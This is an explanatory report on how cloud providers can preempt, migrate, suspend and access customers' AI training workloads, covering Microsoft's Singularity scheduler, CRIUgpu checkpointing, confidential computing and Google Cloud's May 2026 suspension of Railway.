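# What cloud providers can do to their customers' AI workloads: interruption, migration, suspension and access to data

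## How cloud providers control the machines their customers rent

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, storage and networks over the internet. The provider owns or operates the data centre, and the customer sends in software and data and pays for the time the machines run. Much of the AI industry rents computing this way. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), close together on a fast network, and few developers can pay for such a site up front. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observed that the most advanced AI research was happening at, or in partnership with, the hyperscalers. These are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

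A customer who rents machines gives up some of the control an owner has. The provider's software starts the machines, chooses where they run and can stop them, and in some arrangements the provider's staff can reach the data on them. Providers use these abilities daily for repairs, billing and security. A provider could also use them to halt or copy a customer's model, as could a government or intruder working through the provider. Losing service and having data read are separate risks, since encryption doesn't keep a machine running and an uptime guarantee doesn't stop an engineer from reading its disk.

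### The control plane and the data plane

Engineers divide a cloud into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the provider's software that creates, places, changes, stops and deletes customers' resources, and the data plane does the customers' work. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, while the running machine and its disk reads and writes belong to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them.

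On Azure, a single service called Azure Resource Manager authenticates every control-plane request and passes it to the service that will carry it out. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, customers can still reach their stored data when Resource Manager is down. Separating the control plane from the data plane therefore protects customers well against accidental control-plane failures, which usually don't affect running machines, but not against the deliberate use of a working control plane to stop those machines.

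Rules on one plane also tend not to apply to the other. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that prevents users from deleting a database. The lock applies only to the control plane, so a user with the right credentials can still empty the database with ordinary queries.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks to start a training job on 1,000 GPUs. Before anything runs, the provider's identity system checks who is asking and what that person's role allows. The provider operates this system as well as the machines. At AWS, the identity system's control plane creates roles, attaches permissions to them and changes passwords, among other actions listed in *Appendix A* to AWS's guidance on fault isolation. The provider can refuse the request, or it can suspend the whole account, disabling it so that everything under it stops or becomes unreachable.

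Standard contracts give cloud providers wide room to suspend customers. Under the customer agreement that AWS updated in June 2026, the company may suspend any or all services immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers' systems, could expose anyone to liability or could be fraudulent. It may also do so if the customer pays late. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account "highly feasible" and noted that providers already did it widely. They judged it impossible at the time to cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, so a provider that objects to one model may have little choice but to cut off the whole account.

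If the account is in order, the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where and when, looks for machines. It could leave the job waiting or offer fewer GPUs. It could also grant all 1,000 and later take some back for another use, which is called preemption. Some customers agree to this in advance by renting spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider may reclaim it. AWS offers discounts of up to 90% on spot machines and gives two minutes' notice before reclaiming them, according to its *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. The machine then stops, hibernates or is deleted, depending on what the customer chose at the start. AWS reclaims spot machines mainly to reuse the capacity, but its *Spot Instance interruptions* also lists host maintenance and the retirement of old hardware among the reasons.

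Customers protect training jobs against interruption by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the job's state, including the model's weights, from which training can resume. If a job running on 1,000 GPUs is interrupted an hour after its last checkpoint, it loses an hour of work on all of them. Checkpoints must be stored somewhere other than the machine's own disk, because stopping the machine erases the data on that disk, according to AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions*.

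Once the scheduler has found the servers, host software takes over. On most rented machines this includes a hypervisor, the layer that divides a physical server into virtual machines and runs beneath each customer's operating system. From there a provider can pause a machine or move it. The procedure in Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* has three stages:

1. The machine keeps running while Google's software copies all of its memory to another server, tracking the pages that change in the meantime.
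2. The software pauses the machine, typically for much less than a second, and sends the remainder.
3. The machine resumes on the new server, while the old one forwards network traffic until the network has caught up.

For repairs and updates, Google uses live migration, which moves a customer's running machine to another server. Google gives notice beforehand and logs the move, and the customer's operating system keeps running without a restart. The procedure doesn't show the contents of the machine's memory to anyone. But software that can copy a machine's entire memory to a second server provides most of the technical means to copy it elsewhere, unless the hardware has encrypted it.

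GPU machines, which are important for AI, are an exception because Google Cloud cannot live-migrate them. It stops them for maintenance, even when the customer pays full price rather than the spot price, and restarts them afterwards if the customer has chosen this. Most get a final warning of 60 minutes, but several of the newer types get 10. *Manage host events across compute instances* also gives a longer schedule for Google Cloud's large AI machines, with planned maintenance at least 90 days apart and announced 90 days ahead. In an emergency, customers get a few hours' notice, or seven days if they have switched on emergency notifications. Google describes these intervals as approximate.

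The job also needs storage for its training data and checkpoints, and the provider could block access to these files, delete them or copy them. Under the AWS service terms, for example, if AWS reasonably believes that content breaks the law or infringes someone's rights, it notifies the customer and may remove the content itself if the customer doesn't act within two business days. Losing access to storage can matter more than losing the GPUs, because a customer can look for replacement GPUs but can't resume training on them if its only checkpoints are in a suspended account.

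The provider's key service holds the encryption keys for a customer's stored data and decrypts on request. The customer controls how a customer-managed key is used, but the key usually sits in the provider's own key service. The provider could stop a job from reading its data by withholding a key. It might also be able to use the key, and how hard that is depends on the design of the service.

### Four powers in different layers

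A provider can *preempt* a job by taking its machines for something else, *migrate* it to other hardware, *suspend* the account behind it, or *access* its data. The scheduler handles preemption, the host software handles most of migration, and the account system handles suspension. The provider could access data in several ways, including through the hypervisor, the storage system, the key service and the tools its engineers use.

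The provider's powers sit in different layers, so a customer who limits one has usually done little about the others. Reserving machines for a fixed period removes the scheduler's usual reason to preempt them, but an account suspension still stops them. A contract that keeps data in one region limits migration across borders but does not restrict who can read the data within that region.

Confidential computing hardware keeps memory encrypted while in use and can prove to the customer what software is running, which is called attestation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, its purpose is to protect data even from the owner or operator of the system. The processor isolates the virtual machine, and data travels to the GPU in encrypted form. If the design works as intended, an operator who controls the hypervisor cannot read the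 virtual machine's memory. Outsiders can only partly check whether it does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined NVIDIA's system when only one component was open source, and relied on reasoned speculation for some of the others.

Even a perfect design would leave the provider in control of whether the machine runs and whether the GPU's confidential mode is on. According to NVIDIA, the commands that turn this mode on and off come from the hypervisor host, so the customer has to check the attestation before sending in anything secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of online technical notes, lists a host's refusal to run the machine among the things the system does not defend against, since "the host can always crash the system". On Google Cloud, most confidential machines also cannot be live-migrated and have to stop for maintenance. Customers without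 GPUs may therefore face extra interruptions if they choose confidential machines. The choice makes no difference to the 1,000-GPU job in this respect, because Google stops GPU machines for maintenance anyway.

### Four ways of renting

How much the provider can see and do also depends on what the customer rents.

| What the customer rents | What the provider runs | What the provider can see | What the provider can do |
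|---|---|---|---|
| Whole physical servers ("bare metal") | Building, power, network, account system | Billing records, power draw, network traffic | Cut off the network or power, suspend the account, take the server back |
| Virtual machines | All of that, plus the hypervisor | Also how hard the chips are working; memory, unless hardware encrypts it | Also pause, copy or move a running machine |
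| A managed training service | All of that, plus the operating system and the training platform | Also the code and data that the platform handles | Also change, delay or restart the job itself |
| A hosted model reached through an API (a programming interface) | Everything, including the model | Prompts and answers | Also refuse single requests, or change or withdraw the model |

Bare metal removes the hypervisor and leaves the customer in charge of all the software on the server. It gives the customer the most independence of the four, but Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network. A training job spread over 1,000 GPUs cannot run for long without that network.

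Managed services give the provider control over more of the system. In its managed storage and database products, AWS operates the infrastructure, the operating system and the platform, and customers only have access to an endpoint. A managed training service divides control of a training job in the same way, so the provider's software has to handle the customer's code to run it. With a hosted model, the customer rents no machine at all. An ordinary service of this kind has to process each prompt to answer it, so providing the service is almost inseparable from seeing the customer's data.

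A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's workload without opening any files. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collected measurements such as network traffic and chip use to improve their services. These measurements can help distinguish training from everyday use of a model. In training, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic, while in everyday use the load goes up and down. In one experiment they cite, classifiers trained on such measurements distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer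 to a regulator.

They proposed putting these abilities to public use by having providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers run and, in some cases, enforcing rules by denying developers computing power. They called direct inspection of code and data unacceptable, on the ground that providers do not look at customer data without permission, except to keep a cluster healthy or when the law requires it. The same two exceptions appear in the contracts.

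### Four kinds of safeguard

Four kinds of safeguard limit these powers. First, some systems have no access path. AWS, for example, built its Nitro servers without any way for its operators to log in. Second, some systems require approval for access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve certain requests by Microsoft engineers to reach customer data. Third, the data can be encrypted under a key the customer controls, and stronger versions use an external key that the provider never holds. Fourth, a contract or law can forbid the provider from using a power it has.

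A useful way to assess a safeguard is to ask who can change it, whether the customer would notice if it failed or someone bypassed it, what exceptions it has, and whether it holds against a court order. A buyer can learn little of this from a label such as "customer-controlled".

In its default customer agreement, AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. AWS will tell the customer about such an order unless the law forbids it, so a customer might never learn of an order that AWS is required to keep secret. AWS may also modify the agreement at any time by posting a new version, which takes effect when posted. A large AI developer may well negotiate firmer terms.

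The same agreement protects continuity of service much less than the secrecy of customers' content. AWS may end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". This is a lower standard than the one for disclosing content to a government, which AWS does only under a binding order or other legal requirement. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days, and customers who have paid their bills can retrieve it. This does not apply when AWS terminates at a government's request. AWS also accepts no liability for the services being unavailable, beyond any credits under its service-level agreements.

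How well technical safeguards work depends largely on their engineering. Even if a machine has no login for the provider's staff, the provider writes the software and could in principle add one, so much depends on whether customers could detect the change. An approval step covers only the requests listed as needing approval. A court can demand an encryption key from a provider that has it, so it matters who holds the key when the order arrives. A customer who holds the only key can make the data unreadable to everyone else, but has no comparable way to make the provider keep 1,000 GPUs running. To guard against losing them, the customer needs an enforceable contract, a law, or a second provider that already has a recent checkpoint on its disks.

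## How Microsoft's Singularity scheduler interrupts and moves running AI jobs

Microsoft built a scheduler that could freeze a running AI job and continue it elsewhere from the same instruction. Usually, when a scheduler takes machines away from a training job, the job ends and the customer restarts it from the last checkpoint. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's scheduler as a service for the company's AI workloads, designed for hundreds of thousands of GPUs and other AI chips. It could move a job to another cluster, data centre or region, or fit it onto fewer GPUs of the same type. The job's developers didn't have to change their code, and might not notice that the job had been paused, moved or resized.

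Microsoft designed Singularity to keep expensive chips busy. It treated all the chips as one pool and reserved no capacity. If demand for finished models rose, the scheduler could shrink or stop training jobs to free chips for them. It could also move small jobs to free a block of neighbouring machines for a large one, or move jobs off a group of servers before an upgrade.

All this required every job to be interruptible, but in 2022 most training programs could not save and resume their own work. Singularity therefore saved and resumed them from outside the program, much as an operating system pauses ordinary programs. By 2023 Microsoft had renamed the scheduler Project Forge, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft CTO Details Azure Cloud Innovation and Future at Build 2023*. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer and a co-author of the 2022 paper, said the goal was to keep GPU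 use as close to 100% as possible.

### A layer between the program and the GPU

A training program runs on a server's main processor (the CPU) and sends work to the GPU through the GPU maker's library, such as NVIDIA's CUDA. An open-source tool called CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) could already save a running Linux program and restart it later, but not if the program was using a GPU. Singularity therefore intercepted the program's calls to CUDA and passed them to a separate process, the device proxy, which was the only one that communicated with the GPU. Because the program had no direct connection to any GPU, CRIU could save it.

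The program still held the addresses of its data in GPU memory, which could be wrong on a new GPU. The proxy therefore claimed nearly all of the GPU's memory at the start and placed the data at the same addresses every time. It also gave the program stand-in names for objects such as queues of GPU work, and logged the calls that created them. After a move, a new proxy repeated the logged calls and attached the old names to the new objects.

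### Agreeing where to stop

Jobs that run on many GPUs are harder to pause. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, each worker (one copy of the training program, normally with its own GPU) holds the same model and processes different examples. After each small batch, the workers average their results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. This exchange finishes only when all workers take part. If one worker froze after the 100th exchange while another had already begun the 101st, the second worker would wait forever.

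Singularity prevented this by making workers exchange two numbers before each regular exchange. A worker set the first number to 1 if it had received an order to stop, and the second to 1 once it had registered that a stop was coming, either from the order itself or from the other workers' numbers. The software then added up each number across all workers.

Suppose there are 16 workers and the order to stop reaches only one of them. The first total rises from 0 to 1, which signals the order to the other 15, and each worker then finishes one exchange before starting the next. When the second total reaches 16, every worker has confirmed, and all of them can stop at the same point with no data in transit. Shukla and colleagues say the wait lasts at most two batches. The extra numbers travel over the network connections that the job already uses, so the procedure doesn't add a separate channel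 that could fail.

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several, which adds other kinds of exchange. For these jobs, Singularity sent the two numbers only at the end of each batch, when none of the other exchanges were under way. This could delay the stop by a few seconds, but it made the checkpoint smaller.

### Saving a job and resuming it elsewhere

A complete move had five steps:

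1. The scheduler ordered the stop, and the workers reached their common stopping point.
2. CRIU saved each worker's memory and the exact instruction it had reached. The device proxy copied out the GPU memory in use, which held the model's weights and the optimizer state (running statistics that the training method keeps for each weight). Singularity also saved any local files that the job had changed.
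3. The software uploaded everything to remote storage. If several workers held identical GPU data, it uploaded the data once.
4. On the new machines, CRIU recreated the programs. New proxies repeated the logged calls and copied the saved data back into GPU memory.
5. The workers found one another at their new network locations and carried on.

A planned move lost no work because Singularity checkpointed the job at the moment the job stopped. In case of crashes, Singularity also saved each job at an interval the user chose, such as every 30 minutes, and a crashed job resumed from the latest of these saves.

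Singularity used the same method to shrink a job. To reclaim three GPUs from a job with four workers on four GPUs, it checkpointed three of the workers and moved them to the fourth GPU, where all four took turns running. The program still had four workers, so the mathematics of the training stayed the same. Other systems restarted the job with fewer workers, which meant repeating some work and often adjusting the training settings.

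Taking turns on a GPU is slow if each turn requires swapping one worker's data for another's. On a GPU with 32 GB of memory, one swap could take two to four seconds, while the batch itself might take a few hundred milliseconds. But data-parallel workers hold identical weights and optimizer state at the end of every batch, so Singularity kept one shared copy on the GPU. It let only one worker update that copy and skipped the same operations in the others. For most models, this kept the overhead of sharing below 3%, beyond the slowdown from having fewer GPUs. Without skipping those operations, the overhead ranged from 18% to 163%.

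Skipping part of a customer's program is a bigger intervention than pausing it, since a mistake could damage the model without anyone noticing. As a check, Singularity ran the first batch and occasional later ones in full and compared what each worker had changed in memory. If the changes differed, it stopped skipping that code. Singularity also couldn't run a job on fewer GPUs than the model needed to fit in memory, so a model that needed eight couldn't run on four.

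### Which jobs gave way

The scheduler chose which jobs to interrupt based on their service tier. Microsoft set a target GPU time fraction for each tier. This fraction is the time a job would take on its own GPUs without interruption, divided by the time it actually takes.

| Tier | GPU time fraction | Interruptions | When capacity ran short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 95% | Almost never | Shrank last |
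| Standard | 70% | Infrequent | Shrank after Basic |
| Basic | Best effort | Frequent | Shrank first |

A job that needed 100 hours on dedicated GPUs would thus take at most about 105 hours in the Premium tier and 143 in the Standard tier. The percentages were illustrative, and Microsoft was still adjusting them. Singularity enforced each percentage hour by hour, and users paid only for the GPU time they used. The guarantee covered only how fast a job progressed, so the scheduler could choose when to interrupt the job and where to run it next.

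### How much the interruptions cost

Shukla and colleagues tested seven models, with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters, on servers with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Two were internal Microsoft production models. With the device proxy, batches ran between 5% faster and 2.9% slower. Moving a job to the same number of GPUs elsewhere took 28 seconds for a small image model and 141 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model, which ran on 32 GPUs. Shrinking that model's job to 16 GPUs took 228 seconds. In most cases, uploading the checkpoint to Azure's storage and downloading it again took more than half of the time.

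These delays are negligible for a job that runs for days. But 32 GPUs is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model, and Shukla and colleagues did not report separate times for moves between regions. Their measurements are good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence of how quickly Microsoft could have moved a very large job to another continent.

### Checkpoints through the GPU's own driver

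*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of intercepting every call to the GPU. Interception adds work to each call. Many programs have the CUDA library built in, and developers may have to rebuild them before another layer can intercept their calls. Repeating logged calls might not recreate exactly the same state if the original operations ran in an unpredictable order. For their speed comparison, Stoyanov and colleagues tested Cricket, the only open-source system of this type they could find, on a very small neural network. The large overheads in that test don't contradict the small ones Microsoft measured with its own heavily optimised software.

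CRIUgpu extends CRIU with checkpoint functions that NVIDIA and AMD have since added to their GPU drivers. NVIDIA's version has four commands. *Lock* blocks new calls that would change the GPU's state and waits for current work to finish. By default, if this takes more than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu gives up and tries to return the program to its earlier state. *Checkpoint* copies the GPU's contents into the server's main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU then saves the program and the GPU data together. *Restore* puts the data back at its original addresses, and *unlock* lets the program continue. CRIUgpu doesn't intercept the program's GPU calls the rest of the time, so it adds no overhead to normal running.

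Stoyanov and colleagues ran their tests on ten servers with various NVIDIA GPUs and one with an AMD GPU, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives average times for training jobs on a single GPU.

| Model | GPU | GPU memory in use | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | H100 | 54 GB | 77 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 54 GB | 146 seconds | 99 seconds |
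| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | H100 | 58 GB | 89 seconds | 43 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | A100 | 58 GB | 131 seconds | 145 seconds |

Locking took half a second or less. For Llama on the H100, writing memory to disk took 47 of the 77 seconds. The servers had hard disks, so faster storage would probably shorten the pause a lot. In another test, a small version of GPT-2 ran on one A100 and then on four. The checkpoint grew from 10 GB to 41 GB, and saving it took 55 seconds instead of 13, because CRIUgpu saved every GPU's copy of the model, whereas Singularity would have stored the shared data once.

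As of February 2025, CRIUgpu could handle only jobs that ran on a single server, and it could move a job only to a server with the same number and type of GPUs. NVIDIA's checkpoint tool didn't yet support NCCL, the company's library that large training jobs rely on to exchange data between GPUs, although Stoyanov and colleagues expected a later driver to add it. CRIUgpu therefore suited smaller training jobs and finished models on single servers better than the jobs with hundreds of workers that Singularity's method was meant to handle. Stoyanov and colleagues reported that Modal, which runs customers' code in its cloud, and MemVerge, a software company, used CRIUgpu in production. The code is part of CRIU from version 4.0, so other providers can use it.

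Neither system can move a job between different makers' chips. *HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that does this by translating GPU programs into a common form and saving their state in that form. Moving jobs this way is difficult because the chips organise work so differently. For example, NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in step in groups of 32, while Tenstorrent's chips have many independent cores and no such groups. The prototype's results are only preliminary, so a provider that wants to move a job still generally needs free GPUs of the same kind.

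### GPUs in a customer's own virtual machine

Singularity and CRIUgpu both depend on control of the operating system that the job runs on. A provider has this control if it runs a managed training service or runs customers' programs in containers, which are packages that share the host's operating system. Many customers instead rent a virtual machine with GPUs attached directly to it. The GPU driver then runs inside the customer's operating system, where the provider's normal tools can't reach it. The customer can use CRIUgpu there, but the provider can't easily use it from outside.

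The provider could in principle live-migrate the whole virtual machine, but Microsoft and Google both rule this out for machines with GPUs, and Google also rules it out for machines with TPUs, its own AI chips. According to Google Cloud's GPU guidance, maintenance typically stops GPU machines once every two weeks, although the large AI machines have the longer schedule described earlier. Each stop erases the data on the machine's local disks. After a hardware failure, a GPU machine can take up to an hour to shut down.

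More than 90% of Azure virtual machines are eligible for live migration, but Microsoft excludes its GPU machines, the N series, as does its documentation for Azure's Chinese regions. Azure can update the server under most other virtual machines by pausing them with their memory intact, but it can't do this for GPU machines. When an update requires a restart, customers typically have 35 days to choose a time, or 14 if Microsoft is retiring the hardware, though urgent maintenance can come sooner.

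Microsoft's listed reasons for migrating the machines it can migrate include maintenance, failing hardware and "allocation optimizations", so it may move a customer's running machine just to make better use of its servers. Customers whose software checks for such events typically get 15 minutes' notice, but occasionally only 30 seconds.

AWS is less clear about GPUs. According to its *Amazon EC2 Maintenance Help Page*, scheduled maintenance usually means a stop or a reboot, with advance notice. Unlike a stop, a reboot preserves the data on the machine's own disks. AWS does use live migration for some machines on Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer. AWS's *How host maintenance works for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* says that if such a server deteriorates, AWS moves these machines within 24 hours, with their memory intact, and notifies the customer afterwards.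 It reboots other machines with 14 days' notice or stops them with 28 days' notice. AWS doesn't say there which of these applies to GPU machines, so their users would be wise to plan for a stop.

### Spot notices and reservations

Customers on spot capacity get far less time. AWS gives its two minutes' notice only on a best-effort basis, according to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, and warns that a machine may stop before any notice arrives. It recommends that programs check for the notice every five seconds. Machines set to hibernate get no advance warning, because hibernation begins at once. AWS sometimes sends an earlier signal that the risk of interruption has risen. AWS says customers who set a maximum price are interrupted more often, because a rise in the spot price can then end their use too.

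Azure's spot notices are shorter still. In *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*, Microsoft offers up to 30 seconds, on a best-effort basis, to customers who have switched on notifications, though elsewhere it describes 30 seconds as the minimum. Customers should assume they might get less, especially as Azure's spot machines come with no service-level agreement.

On Azure, Microsoft says, a spot machine may lose its hardware to a customer who has bought a reservation. On AWS, a capacity reservation holds a place for a machine even while the machine is stopped. An engineer at DoiT, a cloud consultancy, bought one for a GPU machine that needed less than 30 minutes of maintenance, and wrote that getting GPU capacity back without it could have taken hours. This kind of reservation holds capacity for a restart, but it doesn't exempt the machine from maintenance or preserve what was in its memory.

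### A worked example with a trillion parameters

Whether a notice is long enough to save a checkpoint depends mostly on the checkpoint's size and the storage speed. A model with one trillion parameters and 14 bytes of training state per parameter has a 14 TB checkpoint. Those 14 bytes are typically two for the weight used in calculations, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. Writing the checkpoint takes 70 seconds at 200 GB per second and 280 seconds at 50 GB per second.

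Microsoft's tests suggest that 14 bytes per parameter is a realistic figure but not a high one. A GPT-2 model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 13 bytes per parameter when the program saved its own checkpoint. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU data in Singularity's checkpoint took up about 20 bytes per parameter.

| Warning | Length | Enough at 200 GB/s? | Enough at 50 GB/s? | Slowest speed that would work |
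|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure spot | Up to 30 seconds | No | No | 467 GB/s |
| AWS spot | 2 minutes | Yes | No | 117 GB/s |
| Google maintenance, several newer GPU types | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | 23 GB/s |
| Google maintenance, most GPU types | 60 minutes | Yes | Yes | 4 GB/s |

With the faster storage, the AWS spot notice leaves 50 seconds to spare, but some of that time is needed to detect the notice and reach a safe stopping point. Maintenance notices are long enough in every case if the customer's software checks for and acts on them.

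Suppose this job runs on 10,000 GPUs, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and stops without warning. One failed server stops the whole job, because each exchange needs every worker. On average the job stops 15 minutes after its last checkpoint, so it loses 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 GPU-hours of work, or 5,000 at worst. If the GPUs wait while the job reads its checkpoint back at the same speeds, they waste another 190 to 780 GPU-hours. If the customer has no spare server and waits an hour for a replacement, that wastes another 10,000 GPU-hours.

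Saving more often reduces the loss but can lengthen the job. If training pauses for every save, a 70-second save after each 30 minutes of training makes the job about 4% longer, and a 280-second save makes it about 16% longer. Many developers avoid most of this delay by copying the data in the background while training continues.

Large customers have to prepare for interruptions whatever the provider does, because hardware fails. Stoyanov and colleagues cite Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of the stops. If the job had saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, repeated work would have taken up about 8% of the run. One more stop, ordered by the provider's scheduler, would have made little difference as long as the machines and checkpoints were still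 available afterwards.

### Whether saving a job means being able to copy its weights

Singularity could technically copy the model in a job, because its checkpoints contained the weights and it uploaded those checkpoints to Microsoft's own storage. Microsoft's engineers had also given the device proxy a list of the places in common training software where programs set aside memory for weights and optimizer state. The list was meant to help workers share a GPU efficiently, but it also let the proxy usually distinguish the weights from everything else in memory.

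Someone with a copy of such a checkpoint could try to resume the whole job on other GPUs of the same type without extracting the weights, because the checkpoint included the program and its exact state. They would first need access to the storage and to any keys that protected it, which depends on permissions within the company. Shukla and colleagues reported no use of checkpoints to copy anyone's model.

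The same reasoning applies to CRIUgpu when the provider runs it, because it copies the GPU's contents into the server's main memory and then to disk. AMD's driver accepts checkpoint commands only from the process that opened the connection to the GPU, and only if that process has special system privileges. These restrictions protect users of a shared server from one another, but the server's administrator can grant those privileges.

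The inference is weaker for a GPU attached to a customer's virtual machine, because the provider has no ready-made tool for saving the GPU's state. The provider may still be able to obtain the weights, because the customer's own checkpoints are normally in the provider's storage and the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's main memory unless the hardware encrypts it.

How well encryption protects a checkpoint depends on who can use the key. If the provider's systems can decrypt stored checkpoints, encryption protects against a stolen disk but not against an insider with the right permissions. A customer could encrypt checkpoints before uploading them, but a system like Singularity saves the program's memory. If the key is in that memory, the provider's copy contains both the weights and the key.

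Confidential computing lets a provider move a running virtual machine without being able to read it, because the host handles only encrypted memory. Google can live-migrate two types of confidential virtual machine, and Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* reports that Azure has added a similar feature, which moves them between servers that have proved what software they run. Neither company live-migrates GPU machines, so users of those machines have to make checkpoints themselves. If they do this inside a confidential virtual machine and encrypt the checkpoint before it leaves, the provider can store, copy or delete the file but can't read it.

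## Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway in May 2026

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' applications, and Railway's whole service went down for about eight hours. Google restored the account within 20 minutes, but Railway spent most of the outage waiting for its disks, machines and network connections to return. Microsoft's Singularity saved a job before stopping it, but a suspension without warning gives the customer no chance to save anything and cuts off access to data already on the disks.

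Railway handles the work of running developers' code online. It had over three million users and about ten million services, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026) reported that Railway spent about $2 million a month with Google.

After earlier trouble with Google, Railway had moved its customers' applications to its own servers by March 2025. In 2026 it rented extra machines from both AWS and Google to meet demand. It still kept its API and main database at Google, a risk it judged acceptable.

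### How the outage unfolded

*Incident Report*, by two Railway employees, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), is the fullest description of the suspension. They write that Google suspended Railway's account as part of an automated action against many accounts, without contacting individual customers beforehand.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Automated checks on Railway's API began to fail |
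| 22:19 | Railway's engineers identified the suspension as the cause |
| 22:22 | Railway filed an urgent ticket and contacted its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restored access to the account, but machines stayed stopped and disks unreachable |
| 22:35 | Applications on AWS and on Railway's own servers began to fail |
| 23:09 | The first disk came back |
| 23:54 | All disks were ready, but the network was still down |
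| 01:30 | Machines began to recover |
| 01:38 | Railway was handling visitors' traffic again |
| 04:00 | The dashboard, API and logins were all working |
| 06:14 | Railway moved from repair to monitoring |

Railway's checks began failing at about 22:10 and its engineers found the cause at 22:19, so the suspension must have taken effect before 22:20, the time Khanduri and De Arkland give for it. Google may have recorded the new status at 22:20, after its systems had already begun shutting things down. If the suspension started at about 22:10, it lasted about 19 minutes rather than nine.

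It is also unclear how quickly Google responded. Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, reports that Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, said Google's support team took an hour to engage. This seems inconsistent with a timeline in which Google restored access seven minutes after Railway's ticket. Saraceno may have meant that the team took an hour to start helping with the recovery.

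### Why restoring the account didn't restore the service

Suspending the account stopped Railway's machines and cut off its access to them. When Google restored access, Railway could use Google's control plane again, but its machines were still off and were unusable until Google also restored the disks and the network.

The parts also depended on one another. A virtual machine normally can't start until its disk is ready, and it can't serve anyone until the network works. All of Railway's disks were ready 85 minutes after Google restored the account, but the machines didn't begin to recover for another 96 minutes. When Khanduri and De Arkland published their report, they were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the network delay was on Google's side.

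Railway then had to restart its own software in layers, beginning with the programs that place and build customers' applications. It held back new deployments so that the backlog wouldn't overwhelm its systems. The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so it sent a burst of requests to GitHub, where many Railway customers keep their code. GitHub limited the requests, which blocked some logins and builds for a while.

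Railway ran its databases in several of Google's zones, which are separate groups of data-centre equipment, so that a hardware failure in one wouldn't stop the service. But the databases were all under the same account, so the suspension disabled them all at once.

### Why applications outside Google failed too

Google had no control over Railway's own servers or the machines Railway rented from AWS, and the applications on them kept running throughout. Visitors couldn't reach those applications because Railway's directory of where each one ran was hosted on Google Cloud.

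When someone visits an application on Railway, the request first reaches an edge proxy, a server that looks up the application's location in a routing table and forwards the request. The proxies got their tables from Railway's control plane, which ran on Google's machines. Each proxy kept a temporary copy, so applications outside Google stayed reachable at first. When the copies began to expire at 22:35, the proxies couldn't fetch new ones and started returning "not found" errors. At the worst point, nobody could reach any application on Railway in any region.

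Railway had bought redundant fibre connections between its own servers, AWS and Google, and those connections still worked. If the proxies had kept using their old tables when they couldn't get new ones, most applications outside Google would probably have stayed reachable, although some requests would have gone to the wrong place.

Railway said it would remove this dependency and spread its main database across AWS and its own servers, so that the remaining copies could keep working if one cloud became unavailable. It also planned to keep Google only as a backup for the systems that handle customers' traffic. These changes would protect applications hosted outside Google, but an application running only on Google's machines would still stop if Google suspended the account again.

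Railway's customers also lost access to their own data. They normally retrieved their database backups through Railway's dashboard or API, and both were offline, as InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported. One customer made an emergency move to Azure.

### Google's side of the story

Google had issued no public explanation of the suspension when InfoQ covered it. TechRadar reported, citing an unnamed source, that Google Cloud had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that it might lock them out. Railway said it received no warning. Both accounts could be true if Google warned only some customers, or if its messages didn't reach the right people at Railway.

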